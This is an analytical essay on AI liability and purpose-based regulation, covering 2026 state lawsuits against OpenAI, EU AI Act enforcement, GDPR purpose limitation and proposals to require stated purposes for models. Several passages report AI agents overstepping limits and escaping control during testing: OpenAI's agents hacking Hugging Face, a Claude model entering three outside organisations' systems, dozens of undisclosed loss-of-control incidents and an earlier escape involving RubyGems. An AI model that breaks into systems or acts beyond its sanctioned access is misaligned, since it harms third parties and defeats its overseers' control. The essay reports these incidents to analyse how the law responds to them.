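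The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) has no compute threshold, protects users as well as bystanders, and covers firms that only fine-tune someone else's model. But its version of the human-standard defence would reduce some developers' liability. If a model had behaved as well as a competent person, its developer could also use the defence to defeat a negligence or product claim that the victim could bring under existing law.

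An Illinois bill, SB 3444, openly moves in that direction. Developers of frontier models would not be liable for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met further conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Weil, who worked with legislators on bills in New York and Rhode Island, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Such a law would remove even the $5 billion of expected liability in the example, unless a victim could prove recklessness.

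### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the complaint calls reckless and wilful conduct. Florida is trying something close to Aguirre's rule for executives under existing law.

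Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data. OpenAI could address most of these complaints by changing ChatGPT or its advertising, without changing its plans for more capable models. Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

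The July attack has led to cases about AI development itself. Iowa and fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI, asking it to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A public-interest law nonprofit sued in September, alleging that OpenAI knew before the attack that its agents were out of control, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

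California then filed its own suit on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, then tested them in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. The state also alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It wants civil penalties and court orders to end the danger.

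These suits appear to have changed products more than development so far. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after Florida had sued but before the other states did. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended. The article also describes the precedent the states have in mind, an $18 billion settlement in August under which Meta strengthened child safety on two existing products, Facebook and Instagram.

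The clearest change in development is that four outside evaluators will monitor OpenAI's systems during testing before release. Mills notes that OpenAI announced this on the day California sued. The company may have been responding to the suit, but it also had good reason to act after the attack. OpenAI can still train larger models under this monitoring.

A victory for California might not change that. The state objects to tests without adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could comply by containing its agents better. This would make development safer and perhaps slower. To stop development, a court would have to find that no available safeguard was good enough, which is close to what Aguirre means by "abnormally dangerous".

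### Liability or regulation

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives liability a much larger role than Aguirre does, and rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil argues that developers know far more about their models than regulators do. If developers have to pay for all the harm their models cause, they will use that knowledge to find the right precautions, including ones that no official would think of. He also argues that no regulator could write rules that guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability.

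Weil contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers know how to make plants safe. Congress capped the liability of nuclear plants in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the government later tightened safety rules. Weil thinks this combination almost entirely stifled nuclear energy in the United States. Because liability was capped, the safety rules were probably the main cause, which is a reason for anyone who wants to stop AGI to prefer regulation to liability.

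Aguirre reaches the same conclusion about his own proposal. He hopes strict liability would persuade companies not to build full AGI until they can make it safe, but he writes that ultimately "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". He thinks AI will need regulators with real power, like those for aviation and medicines. As their rules came into force, obeying them could become the new safe harbour. A developer with permission to build an AGI would then face only ordinary negligence claims, and whether anyone built one would depend mainly on the regulator.

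## How existing purpose rules have treated general-purpose models

Two European laws already include rules that depend on what a system or a set of data is for. People call both sets of rules "intended-purpose rules", but they have opposite effects on a developer with no particular purpose in mind.

Under a purpose trigger, a company's duties depend on the use it states for its system. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has to check it for bias, while one that sells a spam filter does not. A firm that states no use has no such duties. Under a purpose requirement, a firm has to name a specific purpose before it begins, and it breaks the law if it can't. The developer of a model meant to do everything could therefore avoid a trigger completely but be unable to meet a requirement.

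The EU's AI Act originally applied its rules according to an AI system's purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, also has a purpose requirement.

### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal would have banned a few uses of AI and required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and let people oversee the system. It defined a system's intended purpose as the use its provider described in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so providers could largely decide through their own wording whether these duties applied to them.

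Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) explained in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that, under this rule, a model with no set use, like the one behind ChatGPT, could not count as high-risk, so its developer was effectively exempt. Another provision passed responsibility to whoever substantially adapted the model for a high-risk use. If a small firm turned OpenAI's model into a hiring tool, the small firm would have all the duties, although it knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model.

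The proposal gave developers a small reason to prefer generality, the opposite of what anyone trying to stop general AI would want. A company that built a tool only for hiring would have to meet the full set of duties, while a company whose model could rank applicants and do many other jobs would have none.

National governments tried to close the gap in December 2022, when the Council of the EU agreed its version of the AI Act. If customers might use a general-purpose system for something high-risk, its developer would have to meet the high-risk duties, in a form the Commission would work out later. Developers could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

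### Regulating the model or its uses

Gebru and her co-signatories published their brief in April 2023, while the European Parliament was still deciding its position. The co-signatories included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, and Alex Hanna of DAIR. Their main argument was that some of a model's faults can't be fixed at the "application layer", the stage at which a company adapts the model for a particular job. A model may have learned prejudices from its training data, or memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents. A hospital that buys the model gets these faults too and, unlike the developer, usually can't inspect the training data to find them.

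Gebru and colleagues also thought that a law about applications would encourage large companies to release unbranded general models, earn money from what customers built on them, and leave the customers responsible for the results. The signatories therefore wanted regulation throughout development, including data collection and testing before release.

They objected most strongly to the exception for disclaimers. A developer could put one sentence in its technical documentation and have no further reason to check anything. They compared these disclaimers to privacy notices, which companies publish and few people understand. Disclaimers would also leave liability with smaller firms that had no control over the model's design.

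Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) took the opposite side in the same month, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*. They argued that the law should focus on high-risk applications, and on the companies that adapt and use a model, rather than on the model. They agreed that the disclaimer would not work, but for a different reason. The developer of a very versatile model knows that somebody will probably use it to summarise medical files or rate loan applications, so it could never exclude those uses in good faith. Almost every large model would therefore count as high-risk.

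The developer would have to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every high-risk use on the Act's lists, plan how to reduce each risk, and test the model's performance in each use. Most of this work would be guesswork about products that might never exist. Hacker and colleagues thought this duty would be nearly impossible to meet, and that only companies like Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford to try. A university group that released a model for research would face the same duties.

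They gave the example of parents who use ChatGPT to write an invitation to their daughter's fifth birthday party. According to press reports, the Parliament was considering a rule that would make all generative AI high-risk unless a person reviewed the output and someone was legally responsible for it. Under that rule, parents who forgot to check the invitation would be running a high-risk system, while a government troll farm that carefully reviewed its propaganda might not be. The developer would have to comply either way, because it couldn't know which users would check.

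The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hacker and colleagues admit that many of the high-risk duties concern training, which the firms adapting a model neither carried out nor saw. They would therefore require developers to share information with those firms under confidentiality agreements, and would let courts protect trade secrets. They also accept that rules against discrimination should apply to developers directly, because some bias comes from the training data. The brief accepts that companies should be responsible for the context in which they use a model.

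On memorised data and built-in prejudice, the brief has the stronger argument, since only the developer can retrain the model. Hacker and colleagues are right that a developer can't foresee every use. But if developers of general models had to analyse every high-risk use under the Council's draft and could not do it, a strict regulator could have kept those models off the European market. Hacker and colleagues saw that as a defect, but someone who agrees with Gebru and Torres that nobody can properly test an "everything system" would have seen it as the purpose of the law.

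Gebru and her co-signatories wanted developers to document and evaluate their models more thoroughly, and warned that a few narrow benchmarks would turn evaluation into a box-ticking exercise. They wrote that it is difficult to ensure a general-purpose model works for every possible use because its tasks are so general. They therefore argued for broader scrutiny, but did not ask developers to choose a narrower product.

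### A compute threshold in a law about purposes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both models and uses, but its high-risk duties still depend on a system's intended purpose. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever their stated purpose. A model falls under it if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Council's draft had defined these systems by what the provider intended them to do, but the final Act goes by the model's abilities, so a developer can't avoid this chapter with a disclaimer. The wording is close to a proposal by Hacker and colleagues, who had objected that the earlier definition would cover a simple image-recognition program and suggested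 "significant generality" of ability, task or output as the test.

Developers who put such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

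Legislators could not use purpose to pick out these riskier models, because the models have none. The Act instead says that a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that precisely in advance, so the Act presumes it when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The law originally sorted systems by purpose, but it came to sort the most general ones by training compute, which safety advocates want to cap.

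Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it. They can argue that their model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters for efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose training took only a third of the threshold compute.

The threshold is a hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap and ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But a developer that passes it has to assess, reduce and report risks, and can then continue. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed would pass it in about 28 hours. A company prepared to buy that many chips can also afford to comply, so the threshold gives it little reason to train a smaller model. However, the duties fall mainly on general models, which reverses the perverse incentive in the 2021 proposal.

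### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office does this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

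The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), they asked how developers protect models against security threats, whether they allow outside testing, and how they monitor models after release.

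By then the Commission had a harder case, involving the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

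The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that both incidents fall outside the Act, since they happened during tests. The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

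These positions are easier to reconcile when a company later sells its model in Europe, because the Commission can then reasonably look back at how the company handled the risks during training. If the company never releases the model, it is less clear that any duty ever began. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

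The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system *for its intended purpose* outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so it could argue that the attack was not real-world testing. The old purpose trigger would then help a developer when its system had done something nobody intended.

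The outcome of the two cases matters for general AI. On the narrow reading, a company could build an AGI, keep it in its own laboratory and use it for research, and little of the Act would apply. On the Commission's reading, the company would at least have to assess and reduce the risks while training any model it meant to sell in Europe, though it would not need permission to train.

The strongest measures in the Act also concern the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model "in extreme cases". A recall would deprive a developer of European customers but leave it with the weights. Another weakness, which Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares, is that a developer can announce that it has shut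 down the offending model and is now using a different one.

Fines are unlikely to do much more. A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could pay at most €600 million, a modest sum for a developer that expects to earn tens of billions from AGI. Regulators also have to learn of an incident before they can fine a company for it. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

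The Commission does not seem to want to slow development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. But the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to pace the technology, which would be voluntary and outside the Act.

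### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This rule, known as purpose limitation, applies to anyone who handles personal data. That includes nearly every developer of a large language model with European users, because the web text they train on is full of names and details about people.

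An organisation that wants to use data for something new usually has to pass a compatibility test, unless the people concerned consent or a specific law allows the new use. The test covers the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) gives the example of a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels and later uses them for a new purpose, training a system that recommends products. The paper also treats training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose.

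A social network that trains a model on its users' old posts is in much the same position as the shop. But a company that copies text from the web may be collecting the data for the first time, so it can say that training was its purpose from the start. There is then no earlier purpose of its own to compare, and the dispute is about whether "training a general-purpose model" is a specific enough purpose.

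Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is a specific enough purpose. It describes a method, while the GDPR expects people to be able to foresee what an organisation will do with their data. If applied strictly, this requirement would be a serious problem for general AI, because a developer that can't say what its model will do can't tell people what their data will be used for.

Regulators have been more accommodating. In 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on how to define the purpose of an AI system. If a developer doesn't yet know how people will use its model, the CNIL asks the developer to state the type of model and the functions it can foresee. The CNIL considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague, but it accepts developing a large language model that can answer questions, write text and code, translate, summarise and classify.

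Britain's Information Commissioner's Office took a similar position under the UK's version of the GDPR in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It warned that developers who rely on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" would struggle to explain what they were doing with the data. It also treats building a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, so a developer can't justify every later product by pointing to the original training.

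The purpose the CNIL accepts already describes ChatGPT fairly well. Neither regulator limits how many functions a developer may list, so the developer of a more general model can write a longer list. The guidance is harder to apply to abilities that appear unexpectedly during training, as happened with GPT-4, but the CNIL asks only for what a developer can foresee. In this form, the purpose requirement makes developers describe a general model more carefully but does not stop them from building one.

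### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than any other European regulator. It opened a case on its own initiative after press reports that a bug on 20 March 2023 had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the bug, the lack of a clear legal basis for using the data, poor information for users and the absence of age checks.

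OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and negotiated with the Garante. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI took a list of corrective steps, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age verification, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts these measures as real improvements to a product with a huge number of users. The block did not affect the model itself. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order and kept running it everywhere else.

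In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to report the bug, inform users and check ages. Although the case was about training, the Garante did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the purpose limitation rule. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) lists breaches of the articles on legal basis and transparency but not the one on purpose. A developer can meet those legal basis and transparency requirements with a better justification and a clearer notice, without making its model any narrower.

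A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers to that country's regulator for its activities across the bloc. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised this as its European base in February 2024. The Garante issued its decision nine months later.

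The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024. The court disagreed, because judges would then have to examine the merits of a case just to determine who could decide it. Other national regulators had already passed their files to the Irish regulator. Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question.

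The annulled fine was the only final decision any European data protection authority had made about the launch of ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The ruling also shows how a developer based outside the EU can choose its regulator. If it faces a hostile authority in one country, it can open an office in another, and the case moves to that country's authority unless the first has already reached a final decision.

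### Whether any regulator stopped a training run

In the closest example, Meta agreed in June 2024, under pressure from the Irish regulator, to pause its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed some identifying details from the data and filtered the model's outputs.

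The pause applied to one source of data in one region, and Meta could keep training models on everything else. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both during the pause. The pause changed which data Meta's later models were trained on and how much say European users had in that, but it did not stop Meta from building large general models.

The Irish regulator went to court against X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024 to stop it from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice, and the case ended the next month. The suspension was permanent, which made it a stronger result than the one against Meta. But a developer that loses one region's posts can usually find other text, and xAI went on to train Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records.

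Italy has also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The ban was still in force in March 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum described it as the most visible result of European data protection enforcement on AI. It keeps the service out of Italy but does not limit what DeepSeek's developers in China can train.

European regulators have a stronger sanction. The Meta dispute led the Irish regulator to ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for guidance on AI models. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024, says that an authority can respond to unlawful training with a fine, an order to erase some or all of the data or, where proportionate, an order to erase the model. Erasing a general model would destroy it, which a fine could not do, but the developer would already have trained it and might have copied it or used it to train others.

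The Board was fairly permissive about whether training is lawful. It accepted that developers may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest", which does not require anyone's consent. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Board did not analyse whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, although that is the part of purpose limitation most directly relevant to companies like Meta.

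In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. This would weaken the Garante's main complaint about training, which was that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis. But it would not by itself settle how specific a purpose must be, because the GDPR requires a specified purpose in addition to a legal basis.

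None of these measures is known to have stopped a company from training a general-purpose model. The AI Act lets developers train models and then regulates what they sell. Data protection authorities have blocked particular services and data sources, but developers have worked around both kinds of block. The purpose requirement has more potential to stop a training run, because a regulator could in principle find that "a model that can do anything" does not count as a purpose. No regulator has yet made that finding against a developer.

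## A rule that every model must have a stated purpose

European regulators make developers state a purpose for the personal data they use, but accept very broad purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, propose a stronger rule that would apply to the model itself, which they call purpose limitation for models. Developers would have to name a legitimate purpose before training, and that purpose would bind anyone who used, changed or passed on the model for as long as it existed.

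### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, designed the rule out of concern that a model made for one purpose could end up serving another, not to stop AGI. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, they imagine a hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of patients' voices. The patients agree because they want to improve psychiatric care. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of customers' phone calls. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not cover the sale. The insurer can also build the model into a larger one that outputs only a risk score, so customers may never learn that anyone estimated their mental health.

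Two rules would prevent this. The first would let a model serve only the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trained a model on a data set to show what those purposes were, even if the data were anonymous. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier state the second rule more loosely, requiring only that the model's purpose be compatible with the purpose of collection. Either version could be a serious obstacle for language models, since hardly anyone posts a recipe or a restaurant review to train a chatbot. But the rules refer to the purpose of whoever collected the data set, so a developer that collects its own data from the web could still name training as its purpose, as it can under the GDPR.

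The proposal is much stricter for the most powerful models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also apply purpose limitation to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which they say rules out models with an open-ended purpose. Read literally, that would ban the models behind all the leading chatbots. Developers would instead have to choose from a list of permitted purposes drawn up through a democratic process.

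They leave the list to later work. As a precedent, they cite the EU's plan for sharing health records, which permits uses such as monitoring public health and forbids others, such as advertising or raising someone's insurance premium. But the permitted uses also include innovation in health care and testing algorithms. A list for AI models would do little to stop AGI if it had even one entry that broad.

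Enforcement would begin before training. A developer would check where its data came from and assess how others might use the finished model, including in ways it did not intend. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. The authority in charge would decide whether the developer could publish the weights. It could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and admits only users whose purpose fits. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the EU's AI Office for this role. The office would have to monitor how people used each registered model, which is a lot of work for a body with such a small model evaluation unit.

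### Intended use in medicine and engineering

The US Food and Drug Administration has regulated products by their purpose for decades. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. Its stated purpose is to detect that one disease in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with it, using photographs from one model of camera. Those limits made the program easy to test. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected about 87% of the cases and correctly cleared about 90% of the patients without the disease.

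The gap in this system is off-label use. Once the FDA has approved a drug or device, doctors may generally use it for other purposes, though the manufacturer may not promote them. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) estimated that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that most of those had little scientific support.

The gap would be wider for AI. Doctors are trained and can lose their licences, but anyone can type a chemistry question into a program sold for tax advice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would bind users as well as developers, but regulators could not watch hundreds of millions of users. They would have to make developers block other uses, and users regularly get round such blocks. Developers also have a reason to state purposes that make their products sound safer than they are. Bertuzzi (2025)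 reports in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some developers already exclude high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their legal duties under the AI Act.

The FDA's powers also start fairly late. A company needs permission to test a new drug on people and to sell it, but not to make the compound in a laboratory. That works because the drug harms nobody while it stays there. Safety advocates fear that an AGI could escape from the laboratory, in which case requiring permission to sell it would come too late.

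Safety engineers use a similar idea called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways in clear weather. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes, so testers try to cover all the essential scenarios within those conditions. Passing these tests doesn't show how the car would perform on city streets or in snow.

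*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends this method to AI in general. An assessor would list the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could come, the groups it might affect unequally and the assets at risk. The assessor would then look for hazards in each combination and rate them by likelihood and severity. Khlaaf says this is impossible for a general model with no defined conditions, because it has too many applications. She draws an analogy to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not certify vehicles in general.

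She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, but this would not necessarily stop a general model. She lists 17 fields, from law to defence. If a developer wanted approval for 50 uses in each field and every assessment cost $1 million, the total would be $850 million. That would ruin a small company, but the largest developers could pay it. The requirement would prevent a general model only if some uses failed their assessments, or if the law limited how many uses one model could have.

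### A developer who wants to "answer any question"

Suppose a developer registers a new chatbot with the purpose "answering any question a user asks". If the law requires only a stated, legitimate purpose, the developer fills in a form and trains the same model it would have trained without the law.

If the purpose must also be testable, a tester needs a representative set of cases, a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and an acceptable failure rate. A tester who sees no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 30,000 cases, that limit is about one failure in 10,000.

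*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why testing works for a model with one task. Evaluators can use the task to decide what to measure and which inputs to include, and other people can repeat the test. For general models, evaluators have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often poor predictors of how a model will do in a particular job.

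The developer could answer by drawing 30,000 questions at random from its records and showing that the chatbot answered nearly all of them well, which is a fair test of the purpose it stated. But if one question in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, a sample of that size will probably contain none. Past questions also provide little evidence about uses that people have not yet thought of. So requiring purposes to be "testable" is not enough. The law would have to make developers name each use and pass a test for it, and no developer could do that for "any question".

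The table lists four purposes a developer might state, from broadest to narrowest. "Medical care" is Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own example.

| Stated purpose | What a tester could check | Effect on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any question | Average quality on past questions | None |
| Medical care | Individual medical tasks, but not all of them | Little, since the work includes conversation, planning and research |
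| Answering patients' questions about their medicines | Answers, against official leaflets and pharmacists' judgement | Limits what the developer can sell, but it may still train a general model |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs from one camera | Error rates in a representative group of patients | A small specialised network is enough |

The third purpose is narrow enough to test, but a developer could train an AGI and sell it only for answering questions about medicines. Wang and colleagues point out that a general model is still general after someone fine-tunes it for one task. A rule about a model's stated purpose would therefore still allow the AGI to exist, as long as that purpose was narrow.

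To prevent that, the law would also have to limit what the model can do. A developer might have to show that its training gave the model no more generality than the purpose needs. This is easy for eye photographs but much harder for patients' questions, because the model has to understand whatever a patient writes, and developers usually teach models language with text on all kinds of subjects. The regulator would need a way to measure excess generality, and training compute is the obvious candidate. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object to the AI Act's compute threshold because a smaller model can also discriminate or invade people's privacy. That objection is good for their purposes, but a purpose rule meant to stop AGI would probably need to include a compute cap.

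Developers could also combine purposes by registering 5,000 narrow uses for a single model, or by training 5,000 narrow models and writing a program that sends each question to the right one. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the number of purposes per model and treat connected models as one system, as Aguirre's compute cap does.

### Who decides what is narrow

The safe harbour for narrow systems in Aguirre's liability rule needs the same definition, since it covers systems with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. But a mistake there matters less, because a developer wrongly denied the safe harbour can still build the system under strict liability, or may qualify in another way, for example because the system is weak. Under a purpose requirement, the same mistake would make a useful product illegal. Developers would therefore fight harder over the definition, and regulators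 would be under more pressure to read it generously.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recognise that people can describe a purpose at different levels of abstraction, so they don't want developers to choose the level. They also object to leaving the choice to the private standards bodies that write the technical details of the AI Act, because voters have no control over them. They want to give the choice to a public body that represents different interests.

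Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, defend a similar division of labour, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Generality has no comparable unit, so a parliament couldn't set such a limit on it and leave engineers to measure compliance.

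A parliament could still say which purposes it accepted, and specialised regulators could write the detailed conditions. The FDA already writes such conditions for medical devices. However, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), experts can set operating conditions well when they understand a system and its surroundings, but struggle with complex real-world systems. A model that worked across medicine, law and finance would also fall under several regulators, and none would be responsible for its generality.

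Definitions also tend to loosen. Under the FDA's main route to market for medical devices, a manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Each device may differ only slightly from the one before it, but the newest can eventually differ a lot from the first. An AI regulator might similarly approve a model for questions about medicines, then illness, then diet and work, without ever deciding to approve a general model.

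Developers might also keep to the wording of the rule while defeating its aim. Wang and colleagues describe how this happened with genetically modified crops. European law targeted crops made with recombinant DNA, so seed companies used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and selected the useful ones. The resulting crops had similar traits and possibly greater risks, but fell outside the law.

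Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues would usually regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. They would accept a rule about the technology only if rules about its use were impractical, the technology itself posed a severe and plausible risk, and the rule's benefits outweighed its harms. Loss of control over an AGI could meet the first two conditions, at least for people who find it plausible, because it might happen before anyone used the system. The third condition depends largely on what society would lose without general models.

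### Models trained in secret, for internal use or abroad

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would cover even a model that was never released, because the developer would have to state its purpose before training. This is an advantage over the AI Act, whose coverage of internal models is disputed. But the authority would depend on the developer to assess and register its own model. Chip sales and electricity use might reveal a large secret training run, but not its purpose. An inspector who knew about the run could demand the registration and compare it with the training data. The purpose rule would therefore work much better alongside the chip records that safety advocates want.

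A developer might not need secrecy, because Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier count "basic research" as a valid purpose. They would require a new review before anyone put the resulting model to practical use. This compromise is sensible for a hospital's depression detector, which does no harm until someone applies it to a patient, but it would be a very large loophole for AGI. A company could build the system as research, use it internally for more AI research, and say that the purpose had not changed. To stop AGI, legislators would have to remove this exemption for large training runs.

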